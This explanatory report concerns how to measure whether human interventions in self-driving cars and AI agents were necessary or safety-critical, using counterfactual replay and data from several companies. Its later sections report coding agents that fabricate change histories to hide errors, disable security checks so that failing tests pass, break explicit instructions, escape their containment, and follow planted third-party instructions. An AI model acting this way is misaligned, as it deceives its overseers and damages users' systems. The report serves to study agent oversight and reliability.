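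To find what caused a failure, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose restoring the agent to the moment in question, changing one thing and letting it run on. They argue that a label based on reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. The same is true of causes of success, so reading the log more closely doesn't help much in judging whether an intervention was necessary.

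### Right at the time, unneeded in the end

A precaution can be the right decision and still turn out to be unneeded. Suppose stopping the agent takes five minutes of the developer's time, and there is a 5% chance that the agent is about to destroy ten hours of work. Doing nothing would lose 30 minutes on average, so the developer should stop the agent, even though 19 times out of 20 nothing would have gone wrong.

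Waymo (2016) told California's vehicle regulator that the test drivers in its self-driving cars take over if they have any doubt about safety, and sometimes just for a smoother ride. It also said its testing didn't aim to minimise disengagements (when a car's autonomous mode is switched off). If a company judged its drivers by how many of their takeovers proved necessary, the drivers would learn to wait longer before acting.

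Whether an intervention was necessary depends on what the agent would have done without it. Only this question bears directly on the agent's reliability, since whether the intervention was justified depends on what the supervisor knew.

When several messages concern the same fault, it is best to imagine removing them all together. Suppose the developer complains that the newest invoice is missing, and later that the total is too low, and one bug caused both problems. Either message alone would lead the agent to the bug, so neither was necessary by itself, but the run fails if we remove both.

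### Google's 341 disengagements

The classic attempt to separate necessary interventions from the rest comes from Google's self-driving car project, later Waymo. It reported to California on 14 months of testing that ended in November 2015, during which its cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode.

Drivers and cars switched self-driving mode off many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. California required companies to report only the cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the driver to take over, which left 341. The car detected a fault and handed over control in 272 of these, and the driver stepped in for safety in the other 69.

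Google then simulated what the car would have done in those 69 cases if the driver hadn't acted. It found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, and that its own behaviour would have caused 10 of those collisions.

| What counts | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Those started by the driver for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
| Those followed by a contact in simulation | 13 | 32,641 |
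| Those where the car's behaviour would have caused the contact | 10 | 42,433 |

The same cars on the same roads look 34 times as reliable in the last row as in the first. But the last step, from 13 to 10, removes three cases because the car would not have been to blame for the contact, even though the driver still had to intervene to prevent it.

The 13 is also probably too low as a count of necessary interventions. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes* quotes Google as saying that it still found behaviour in the other 56 cases that could cause a contact elsewhere, such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction hits nothing, but most people would say it had failed. The number of necessary interventions depends on what we count as failure, so we have to settle that before running a simulation.

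The 13 also excludes all 272 handovers by the car. Some were surely necessary, because a car with a broken connection between its main and backup computers needs somebody to drive it. Others may not have been, since Google set cautious thresholds for handovers. If all 272 were necessary, the total would be 285, or one every 1,489 miles.

It also matters which of the two groups is changing. In the following year, reportable disengagements fell by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. According to Waymo, handovers by the car fell by 89%, but safety disengagements by drivers fell by only 19%. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from cars handing over control less often.

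### How the replay works, and where it can err

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe a later version of the method in detail:

1. The simulator receives the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data. It runs the car's software from there to predict where the car would have gone.
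2. It checks whether that path ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, a model of human reactions replaces the other person's recorded movements, because they might have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how serious the contact would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car would have hit.

The third step deals with the main weakness of replay, which is that it leaves out how other people would have reacted to a different situation. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo that slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The driver takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never needs to brake. In a naive replay, the Waymo slows down while the car behind keeps its original speed and hits it, a crash that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided.

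The model of human reactions introduces its own errors. Drivers react at different speeds, which can determine whether the cars touch, but the published results use a single response for each situation. The simulator also applies the model only when the paths overlap in the second step. Suppose a cyclist rode straight on because the test driver braked, but would otherwise have swerved into the car's path. If the cyclist's recorded path doesn't cross the car's simulated path, the replay will miss the contact.

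Waymo calls these simulations informative but not definitive. Replay works as well as it does partly because events have little time to diverge in the few seconds it covers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company also uses closed-track tests to check the simulator's assumptions, such as how the car brakes. But Waymo built the simulator, ran it and published the results, so outsiders have to trust the company for much of this. In response to the 2015 report, Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release video and technical data from the disengagements.

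Even with these weaknesses, most disengagements were almost certainly not needed to prevent a contact. In 6.1 million miles with a trained driver on board in 2019, Waymo found 29 simulated contacts, and no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If 29 is less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles, compared with about one simulated contact every 210,000 miles.

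### When companies decide what was necessary

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, builds necessity into a figure it reports to investors. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines the Autonomy Performance Indicator as the percentage of commercially representative miles on its launch route that fall into any of these groups:

- miles on which the truck needed no support from a person on board or on site
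- miles driven autonomously with remote input from Aurora
- miles on which the truck got support, but Aurora decided afterwards that it hadn't needed it, through "internal analysis including simulation"

Aurora also reports the share of loads that score 100%, and this figure depends much more on the judgement about necessity than the indicator does. Suppose each of 100 loads travels 200 miles and needs support for two of them. The indicator is 99%, but no load scores 100%. If Aurora then decides that half of the loads hadn't needed their support, the indicator rises only to 99.5%, while the share of perfect loads rises from 0% to 50%.

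In the last quarter of 2024, 79% of loads scored 100%. Aurora said the figure would have been 88% without the first two weeks, when it had a software problem. Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported 95% for the following quarter, just before the trucks began driving without anyone on board.

Aurora decides which support was necessary, and it looks better each time it decides that some wasn't. The letter gives the result but not the number of takeovers that the third rule excused. The indicator also excludes remote help, however badly the truck needed it, but counts a flat tyre against the truck, which is why Aurora never expects the indicator to reach 100%. So it is closer to a measure of how often someone has to be at the truck, which costs Aurora the most.

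Tesla's measure is much vaguer. In its September 2024 plan for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives while the owner supervises, Tesla promised a version with about three times the "miles between necessary interventions", then one with about six times. In October, according to Teslarati, Tesla said it was already seeing a fourfold increase over version 12.5.4.

Tesla gave no definition of "necessary" with these claims. CleanTechnica's *"Tesla AI" Lays Out Coming Release Roadmap* (2024) asked how the company could classify what must be a huge number of daily interventions. Electrek (2024) objected that Tesla refused to share the underlying data. Without that data, a multiple is hard to interpret, because a fourfold increase could be from 50 miles to 200 or from 500 to 2,000.

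Tesla owners who logged over 14,000 miles of their own drives with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.1 recorded a disengagement every 31 miles and a "critical" one every 174 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. The person who stepped in usually decides whether a disengagement was critical, without being able to see what the car would have done next. The rate also depends on the mix of roads. Fortune (2025) reported that a later version averaged only 40 miles between critical interventions in cities, far fewer than its overall average.

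Tesla came closer to a definition in its case for approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* describes tests on fixed routes in six cities between June and November 2025, with Tesla-trained drivers. It counts a test as failed if the driver's disengagement was "deemed necessary to maintain safe operations or prevent traffic law violations". Elsewhere on the same page, however, it counts a test as failed whenever the driver intervenes. The results add up to 2,267 fails in 233,021 tests, or about one in 103. These are the interventions that someone judged necessary if the first definition applies, but all interventions during the tests if the second does, in which case the necessary ones could be far fewer.

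### Replaying an agent's run

Software agents are in some ways easier to replay than cars, because a computer can often restore files and conversations exactly, with no need to simulate other drivers. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. They restored a failed run to the point just before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one proposed by another model, and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

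causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second term, the success rate when nobody steps in, is often well above zero, even for runs that failed the first time. Canale and Soulis chose runs that nearly always failed when restarted from an early point. When they restarted these runs from a random step, with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A supervisor who had typed something useless at those steps could have claimed credit for more than a quarter of the runs.

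In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer left something out. Seven of the 13 models proposed a better email that led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the agent's own email. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five of its continuations failed, while three of five succeeded when the agent was left alone. Five attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely, but they show why it is worth replaying the run with the intervention, to see whether it worked, and without it, to see whether the agent needed help.

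The same method would work for human interventions:

1. Save the files, running programs and conversation just before the person's message reaches the agent.
2. Restore that state in an isolated copy and leave the message out.
3. Let the same version of the agent continue to the end, many times.
4. Judge each result by the standard applied to the real run. The share that fails is the estimated chance that the run would have failed without help.

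The meaning of "leave the message out" is less clear when the agent has stopped and is waiting. If nobody answers its question, the run never finishes, so every answer would be necessary. Replying "use your own judgement" is more useful, because it tests whether the agent needed that particular answer. For a refused permission request, the test should be to approve the action in the replay and observe the result. If the agent had already delivered its work, as with most corrections, there is nothing to continue, and it is enough to check whether the work was acceptable as delivered.

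### Ten interventions, four totals

Replaying a run many times gives a probability, so a team that wants a count must decide how to convert one into the other. Suppose a team replays ten interventions. Without help, the run would have failed 90% of the time for two of them, 50% for three, and 10% for five.

| Counting rule | Necessary interventions |
|---|---|
| Count every intervention | 10 |
| Count those with a failure chance of at least one half | 5 |
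| Count those with a failure chance above one half | 2 |
| Add up the chances | 3.8 |

The last row is the expected number of failures that the interventions prevented, if the help always worked:

2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.8

The two thresholds sound almost identical, but one gives 5 necessary interventions and the other gives 2, because three interventions fall exactly at the cutoff. With five replays each, both rules require at least three failures, so each of those three interventions has an even chance of being counted as necessary, and the team's total could be anywhere from 2 to 5 by chance.

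Adding up the chances of failure gives a more stable count than applying a threshold. If the true chance of failure is p and the team replays an intervention n times, the estimate of p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. These variances sum to 1.38/n over the ten interventions, so the total has a standard error of about 0.5 with five replays each and 0.26 with twenty. Adding up the chances also gives some weight to precautions, which a threshold leaves out. A hundred interventions, each with a 5% chance of failure, count as zero under either threshold, although about five runs would have failed without them.

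Somebody investigating a particular incident will want to know which interventions were necessary, and a sum of 3.8 doesn't show that. It is better to give them the probability for the intervention in question, along with the number of replays used to estimate it.

### What gets in the way of replay

An agent that books flights or sends emails does things that a replay can't undo. Replaying the run 20 times on the real systems could send 20 emails. *Belayer* (2026), a system that recovers agents from crashes during training, can restore files and running programs but not outside systems, so it isolates the agent from them. A team could do the same with a copy of its shop and a fake mail server, but it can rarely copy somebody else's website. If the agent was downloading invoices from a supplier, the login may have expired or the supplier may have redesigned the page by the time anyone replays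 the run.

Restored copies of a saved state can all behave alike and still differ from the original run if the saved state left something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

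This is less worrying for estimates of necessity, because replays are supposed to vary and only need to fail as often as the original run would have. But the experiment shows that restored runs can agree with one another and all be wrong, so a team should also compare some of them with uninterrupted runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measured comparison in the replay methods they reviewed, which include *DoVer* (2025) and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

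The time needed to save and restore a run is a smaller obstacle. *RippleCP* (2026), which tests when coding agents should save their progress, took about 4 seconds on average to save a state and 10 to restore it. Its saved states contain the files and the conversation but not running programs, so a replay could go wrong if the agent had left a server running. The ranking of the same two choices sometimes reversed when they were compared again, because the agent's behavior is random. *RippleCP* repeated these unstable comparisons and kept the inconsistent results, which is also the right approach when testing whether an intervention was necessary.

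A team also needs the same version of the agent, and a company may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to replay a run. Replaying the run with a newer model would only show what the newer model would have done. Waymo still had both versions of its software but chose the old one, because its engineers had improved the new one by studying those same disengagements, which would have made the results look too good.

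When replay is impossible, people have to judge necessity by reading the log, and their judgments will be uncertain. At least two people should judge each intervention separately, with "unclear" as an allowed answer. If they find that three interventions in ten were clearly necessary, four clearly weren't and three are unclear, they should report that between three and six in ten were necessary. They can leave out mandated approvals unless the approver refused or changed something.

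### Needed interventions that nobody made

These methods all start from an intervention that took place, so they miss cases where the agent needed help and nobody stepped in.

Suppose an agent needs rescuing in 6 of every 100 runs. One supervisor catches all 6. Another is busy and catches 2, and the other 4 runs fail. If we count only necessary interventions, the agent looks three times as reliable with the second supervisor, who has 2 to the first's 6. If we add the failures that an intervention could have prevented, both get 6.

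Such misses probably become more likely as agents improve. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said in response to the 2015 report that ordinary drivers find it very hard to keep watching a system that works so well. A reviewer at Electrek who had warned about this for over a decade reported becoming complacent after driving a Tesla for hundreds of miles at a time without having to intervene. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study likewise failed to refuse a dangerous command.

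Anthropic knew about those misses because it had planted the commands. In ordinary use, a team has to look for misses by checking a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened. If one of these runs failed, the team can replay it with a correction and see whether it succeeds. A failure counts as a missed intervention only if the supervisor could have seen the problem in time and fixed it. In the tests by Canale and Soulis, the best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points when it could change one action in a failed run, but all 13 models failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. Those five may have needed more than one correction, or the agent may have been unable to do the tasks.

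Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened, without telling them which would fail. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and raised false alarms in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded. But the interventions often didn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run, which would look perfect in a log that recorded only whether someone had stepped in, yet it raised the success rate by only 31 points. It tended to act early and have the agent read another document, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

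Waymo avoids much of this problem for its cars by publishing both the contacts that happened and those its drivers prevented. Schwall and colleagues list 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, 47 in all. If a driver reacts too late to prevent a contact, it counts as actual instead of simulated, and the total stays the same. In eight of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from behind, so these were not missed interventions.

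## Was safety at stake, or only preference?

A replay can show that a run would have failed without help, but "failed" could mean a lost database or a date in the wrong format. To judge how dangerous an agent is, we also need to know what would have gone wrong. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists the human intervention rate as a measure of AI safety, alongside the severity of harm. The raw rate is a poor measure of safety because people mostly step in to steer an agent and only sometimes to prevent damage.

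### Four cases

Whether an intervention was necessary is a separate question from whether safety was at stake, and all four combinations occur. In these examples, the agent is again building the invoice button.

| Case | What the developer does | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safety-critical | Stops a test script that empties the invoice table, which the tests share with the live shop | The shop loses its invoices |
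| Necessary for a preference | Points out that the export has American dates, although the request specified European ones | The export doesn't meet the request |
| Discretionary and precautionary | Tells the agent to back up the invoice table before changing it | The change works, and nobody needs the backup |
| Discretionary and a matter of taste | Asks for the label "Download" instead of "Export" | The button works just as well |

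Precautions are hard to classify as safety-critical interventions, because the developer didn't prevent any harm if nothing would have gone wrong. It makes more sense to classify them by whether harm was a realistic possibility, given what the developer could see when they acted. A count that left out every precaution would include only near-disasters, and nobody can identify those with certainty.

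Replays can measure necessity and danger separately if someone sorts the bad outcomes by severity. Suppose a team restores a run 20 times without the developer's message. The agent delivers a good export 14 times, gets the dates wrong 5 times and wipes the table once. The estimated chance that the run needed help is 30%, but that of serious harm is only 5%. The second estimate is much less reliable. Even if the agent never wiped the table in 20 replays, the true chance of a wipe could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

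A supervisor's motive is a poor guide to whether safety was at stake. A nervous developer may stop the agent from deleting a temporary folder that nobody needs. Another may ask for a different software package out of habit, unaware that the agent had picked a malicious one. The second intervention was safety-critical because it prevented harm, even though the developer was only expressing a preference. A log should therefore record the action the person stopped or changed, as well as their stated reason.

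### A historical example: Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple once switched from counting every disengagement of its self-driving cars to counting only those it considered important. The figures are from 2017 and 2018, so they can't be used to judge current cars, but they show how much a change of definition can affect a result.

Apple explained the switch in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated 21 December 2018, which AppleInsider quotes. Apple's test drivers had to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as roadworks, an approaching emergency vehicle or an unexpected object in the road. The software also returned control to the driver when it detected an error. Until June 2018 Apple reported all of these events, an approach it called "over-inclusive". From July it reported only those that might have led to a safety-related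 event or a breach of traffic rules.

| Period | What Apple counted | Events | Miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements | 76,557 | 24,604 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | "Important" disengagements | 28 | 56,135 | 2,005 |
| December 2017 to November 2018 | A mixture of the two | About 69,500 | 79,745 | 1.1 |

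The second rate looks about 6,200 times as good as the first. People usually quote the third rate, which Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) used to rank Apple last among the companies testing in California. That rate covers the DMV's normal reporting year, which included seven months under Apple's old rule and five under the new one. About 70% of that year's miles fell under the new rule, but nearly all of the disengagements fell under the old one, so the 1.1 doesn't describe Apple's rate under either rule.

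Apple's whole first report also averages about 1.1 miles per disengagement. *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) gives the report's totals as 76,585 disengagements over 80,739 miles. Apple's report starts in April 2017, when the company got its permit, instead of in December.

The new definition probably explains most of the jump from 0.32 to 2,005 miles, but not all of it, because Apple's testing also changed. Its cars drove about 1,700 miles a month before July 2018 and about 11,200 a month afterwards, which suggests that the cars, the routes or both were different.

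The disengagement rate was also improving before Apple changed the counting rule. Smart Cities Dive attributes the 79,745 miles to the reporting year, which leaves only about 1,000 miles before December 2017. Subtracting the year's disengagements in the same way leaves about 7,100 for those miles, or one every 0.14 miles. From December to June, under the same counting rule, there was one every 0.34 miles, more than twice the distance.

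Someone would have to apply the new rule to the old events to separate the effect of the definition from other causes. If the new definition explained the whole change, only about 12 of the original 76,557 disengagements would have counted as important. That is possible, because Apple told its drivers to be very cautious, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

Fortune (2021) reported that Apple's cars had one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and every 145 miles in 2020. Apple had written that it expected to focus on important disengagements in future. If it did, the 2019 result was about 17 times worse than the one for late 2018. The cars might have performed worse or faced harder tests, or Apple might have again changed what it counted.

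Apple removed safety interventions from its count as well as matters of taste. Most of the manual takeovers it removed were probably precautions, such as a driver taking over at roadworks because company policy requires it. Leaving these out is reasonable when measuring how often the car came close to trouble, but not when measuring how much of the road it could handle alone. A car that needs its driver at every set of roadworks isn't ready to drive without one, even if the driver always takes over in good time.

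### California's old and new rules

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced replacements that include data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters on the proposals had asked for the change to avoid burdensome reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

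The DMV now describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes it more narrowly, as covering only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safe operation. Google followed this narrower version in its 2015 report.

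The DMV's description fits Apple's early reports better than it fits the rule. The rule's definition was already about safety, but companies applied it differently, and some reported far more than it required. That inconsistency was at least part of the problem with the old reports. When the DMV released the 2018 figures, it had already cautioned that it didn't intend the reports as a comparison between companies. A stricter shared definition, with examples of what to leave out, might have fixed some of the inconsistency without ending the reports.

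Under the new rules, a company must report a test driver's takeover when the driver was responding to a system failure. This means a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must also report two kinds of event that don't depend on a driver's judgement:

- *Immobilisation.* A car without a driver stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
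- *Hard braking.* A test car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

There is a good case for the change. Careful drivers no longer make a company look bad, so it has less reason to discourage precautions. The old reports covered only cars under a testing permit, while the new reports on failures and immobilisations also cover cars in commercial service. Counting driver takeovers is also of little use for cars without drivers, which covered nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025.

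The main objection is that a car can make a dangerous decision while all its parts are working. Suppose the car sees an oncoming vehicle clearly but misjudges the gap, and the test driver stops it from turning. A company might reasonably decide that nothing had malfunctioned. Because the driver stepped in before the car crashed or braked on its own, the event might not appear in any of the new reports. Takeovers started by the driver are most at risk of going unreported, and Google's replay suggested that 13 of them had prevented a contact.

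Outsiders also lose a record they could compare from year to year. Adam Scow of Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow in 2019, before this change, that the public could see what companies were doing on the roads only because of California's rules. The public can still examine the new reports, but these can't continue the old series.

A team that supervises software agents could make the same mistake by counting only crashes, time-outs and failed tool calls. An agent may delete the wrong table without triggering an error message.

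### What counts as harm from a software agent?

Software agents more often cause losses of data, secrets or money than injury, which is the obvious harm to look for with cars. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, catalogued 72 incidents in which agents had caused harm in real use. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents. In another 10 the agent disclosed data, and in 10 more it got out of the environment meant to contain it. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72, so a supervisor who watched only for hackers would have missed most of these incidents.

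*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) offers a five-point scale for grading how bad an error is and applies it to 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate harm that nobody can reverse | Deleting over 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair | Inventing a history of code changes to hide errors |
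| 3, medium | Damage that goes unnoticed | Disabling security logic to get past failing tests |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Restructuring code without a good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | An odd choice of variable name |

Of the failures, 150 were graded critical (grade 5) and 176 high (grade 4). If only grade 5 counts as safety-critical, 27% of the failures qualify, and including grade 4 raises the share to 60%. Grade 4 is the better cut-off for interventions, because a security breach or an outage is harmful even if the damage can be repaired. Neither percentage measures how often agents' errors are serious in general, because people are more likely to report a deleted project than a badly named variable.

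*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) uses a simpler scale, dividing bugs into "corruption", "broken", "degraded" and "cosmetic". The distinction between the first two is useful for judging interventions. The feature is broken if the export shows a wrong total that disappears when the developer reloads the page, but the agent's code has corrupted the shop's accounts if it saves that total to them. Data loss and security bypasses also count as corruption.

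These scales grade damage, but a successful intervention often leaves no damage to grade. One alternative is to grade the action the agent was about to take. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring against agents' mistakes, gives each kind of action a default score for irreversibility. Reading a file scores 0, changing a file under version control 0.10, deleting something that can be restored 0.70, sending an email 0.80, making a payment 0.90 and permanently deleting something 1.00. A company should adjust these defaults to reflect its own backups and approval steps.

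*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ranks actions differently. Its lowest tier contains reversible changes that stay with the user, its middle tier contains deletions and messages to other people, and its top tier contains payments and leaked credentials. A permanent deletion therefore scores highest on the irreversibility scale but falls only in the middle tier here. Both rankings are defensible because they measure different things. Sending a customer a correct invoice is irreversible but harmless, while a leaked password can be changed in a minute but may be misused before then.

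On the same benchmark, agents weren't reliably more careful when more was at stake. They followed planted instructions from people other than the user in 46% of runs when the action was reversible, and in 45% when it involved money or credentials. Supervisors therefore can't assume that an agent will take more care before a dangerous step.

Fortunately, such steps seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were independent and equally likely at every call, a run with 40 calls would have a 27% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so many coding runs have none while an agent that answers customers' emails has dozens.

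Most of the 0.8% of calls that Claude judged irreversible are presumably what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how often people need to intervene for safety. Claude also judged each call by itself, so it couldn't assess the combined effect of a series of calls, and it couldn't tell real actions from tests.

Reversible actions can also do serious harm. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the prices. The developer could have cancelled it on the first day, but noticed only when a bill for $2,400 arrived six months later. The right set-up would have cost about $30.

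Once a team has graded its interventions, it may be tempted to combine the grades into one score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, show how to do this and why it can mislead. For each agent they compute

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

where a violation is a breach of a set rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and its severity is 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Suppose one agent commits low-severity violations in 8% of tasks, and another commits high-severity violations in 2%. Both score 0.98, although most people would much rather have the first agent handle their money.

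Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. For the same reason, a team should report safety-critical interventions on their own line, with their grades, even if there are only two among hundreds.

### Do preference-driven interventions say anything about reliability?

A measure of reliability should leave out interventions that reflect only how fussy the supervisor is, such as the one over the button's label. It shouldn't leave out every preference-driven intervention, because some preferences are part of the request.

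The shoes and the toothpaste in CowCorpus were both matters of preference. But an agent that picks $140 shoes when the user set a $100 limit has failed, even though nobody has been harmed, so correcting it should count against its reliability. If the user swaps a toothpaste that the agent had no reason to avoid, that shouldn't count against it.

An agent should respect some preferences even when the user hasn't stated them. The developer with the $2,400 bill may never have set a budget, but nobody wants to pay 80 times as much as necessary. The agent could have checked the size of the dataset and the price of the database before choosing, and the lack of a stated limit doesn't excuse its failure to do so.

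A stated preference can also be a safety rule whose purpose the agent doesn't see. In 221 of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas examined (40.4%), the agent had broken an explicit instruction. One developer told Claude to add new code to a live system without modifying what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. If the developer had stopped that edit in time, a reviewer might have recorded the intervention as a minor preference about how the agent worked. The 40.4% covers only reported failures, but it is a good reason to check what an instruction was meant to protect before classifying it as a preference.

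The classification can change during a run. While the $140 shoes are only in the basket, correcting the agent enforces a preference. Once the agent is about to press "pay", the user's money is at stake, and stopping it is safety-critical. A mistaken purchase is less serious if the shop gives refunds. A log should record how far the agent had got when the person intervened.

The remaining interventions express preferences that the agent couldn't have known. They aren't evidence of unreliability, and they may become more common as an agent improves. A developer who has to rescue the invoice table has little time to think about the button's label, but when the agent keeps the table safe and gets the totals right, the label may be the only thing left to change.

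## How far does the definition change the measured reliability?

In an invented example, the choice of counting rule changes one agent's intervention rate by a factor of 78 and reverses the ranking of two agents. The gaps in real records are elevenfold in *SWE-chat* (4.5% against 50.2% of turns), 34-fold for Google's cars, and about 6,200-fold for Apple's, though Apple's testing also changed.

### Two agents, five counting rules

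Two coding agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Agent A asks when it is unsure what the supervisor wants, while Agent B guesses. The supervisor grants every approval request and starts every takeover.

| Human act | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 300 | 300 |
| Clarifying answers | 60 | 5 |
| Corrections | 15 | 40 |
| Redirections | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers | 3 | 8 |
| Aborts | 2 | 7 |
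| Total | 390 | 370 |

Dividing by 100 gives the number of interventions per run under each rule.

| What counts | Agent A | Agent B | Who looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.90 | 3.70 | B |
| Everything except approvals | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |
| Only what the supervisor started | 0.30 | 0.65 | A |
| The same, without redirections | 0.20 | 0.55 | A |
| Only takeovers and aborts | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |

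A's rate is 78 times as high in the first row as in the last, and B's is about 25 times as high. Someone comparing A's 0.05 with B's 3.70 would think A was much better, while someone comparing A's 3.90 with B's 0.15 would think B was.

The ranking reverses when clarifying answers drop out. B needed 55 fewer answers than A, but it also needed 25 more corrections, 5 more takeovers and 5 more aborts. If an answer counts as a fraction w of any other intervention, and approvals don't count, the totals are equal when

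30 + 60w = 65 + 5w

which gives w ≈ 0.64. So B looks better only to someone who thinks that answering a question is at least about two thirds as bad as having to correct the agent. Under the compromise rule, which counts an answer only if the agent could have found it alone, A still does better unless that is true of more than 35 of its 60 questions.

Both agents needed 300 approvals, so counting approvals doesn't change the ranking here, but it makes the difference look trivial. B's lead is 0.20 interventions per run in both of the first two rows, which is 5% of A's rate with approvals and 22% without them.

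A different problem with the narrowest rule is that it leaves few events to compare. If the two agents were equally good and every act were independent, a split as uneven as 5 to 15 would still come up about 4% of the time. Under the third rule, a split as uneven as 30 to 65 would come up about 0.05% of the time.

### How many runs did nobody touch?

The share of runs without an intervention depends on how the interventions are spread across runs, so these totals can only set limits on it. A run can have only one abort, so A's two aborts mean at least two runs had an intervention. A's other interventions could all have happened in those two runs or been spread over as many runs as possible.

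| What counts | A's runs with no intervention | B's runs with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% to 98% | 0% to 93% |
| Everything except approvals | 10% to 98% | 30% to 93% |
| Only what the supervisor started | 70% to 98% | 35% to 93% |
| The same, without redirections | 80% to 98% | 45% to 93% |
| Only takeovers and aborts | 95% to 98% | 85% to 93% |

We can be sure that A had more untouched runs only in the last row. Under the third rule, A's 30 interventions might have occurred in 30 different runs, leaving 70% untouched, while B's 65 might all have occurred in 10 runs, leaving 90% untouched. B would then have a larger share of untouched runs despite averaging more interventions per run. If interventions were spread randomly across runs, about 74% of A's runs and 52% of B's would be untouched, but real interventions probably cluster in the hard tasks.

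Some of the runs without human intervention may also have failed, so the share that an agent completed unaided could be lower than any of these figures.

### OpenAI's long tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the "4-8 hour" group involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long the task would take a person. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

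Neither the post nor its methods appendix defines "intervention", though the preceding sentence mentions "significant human steering", which sounds more like corrections and redirections than approvals.

If OpenAI counted every human act after the opening instruction as an intervention, the figure could be impressive. As many as half of the successful tasks might have been completed without even an approval, on work that would take a person most of a day. If it counted only corrections and takeovers, somebody fixed or did part of the work in more than half of the successes, and the rest may have involved many answers and approvals.

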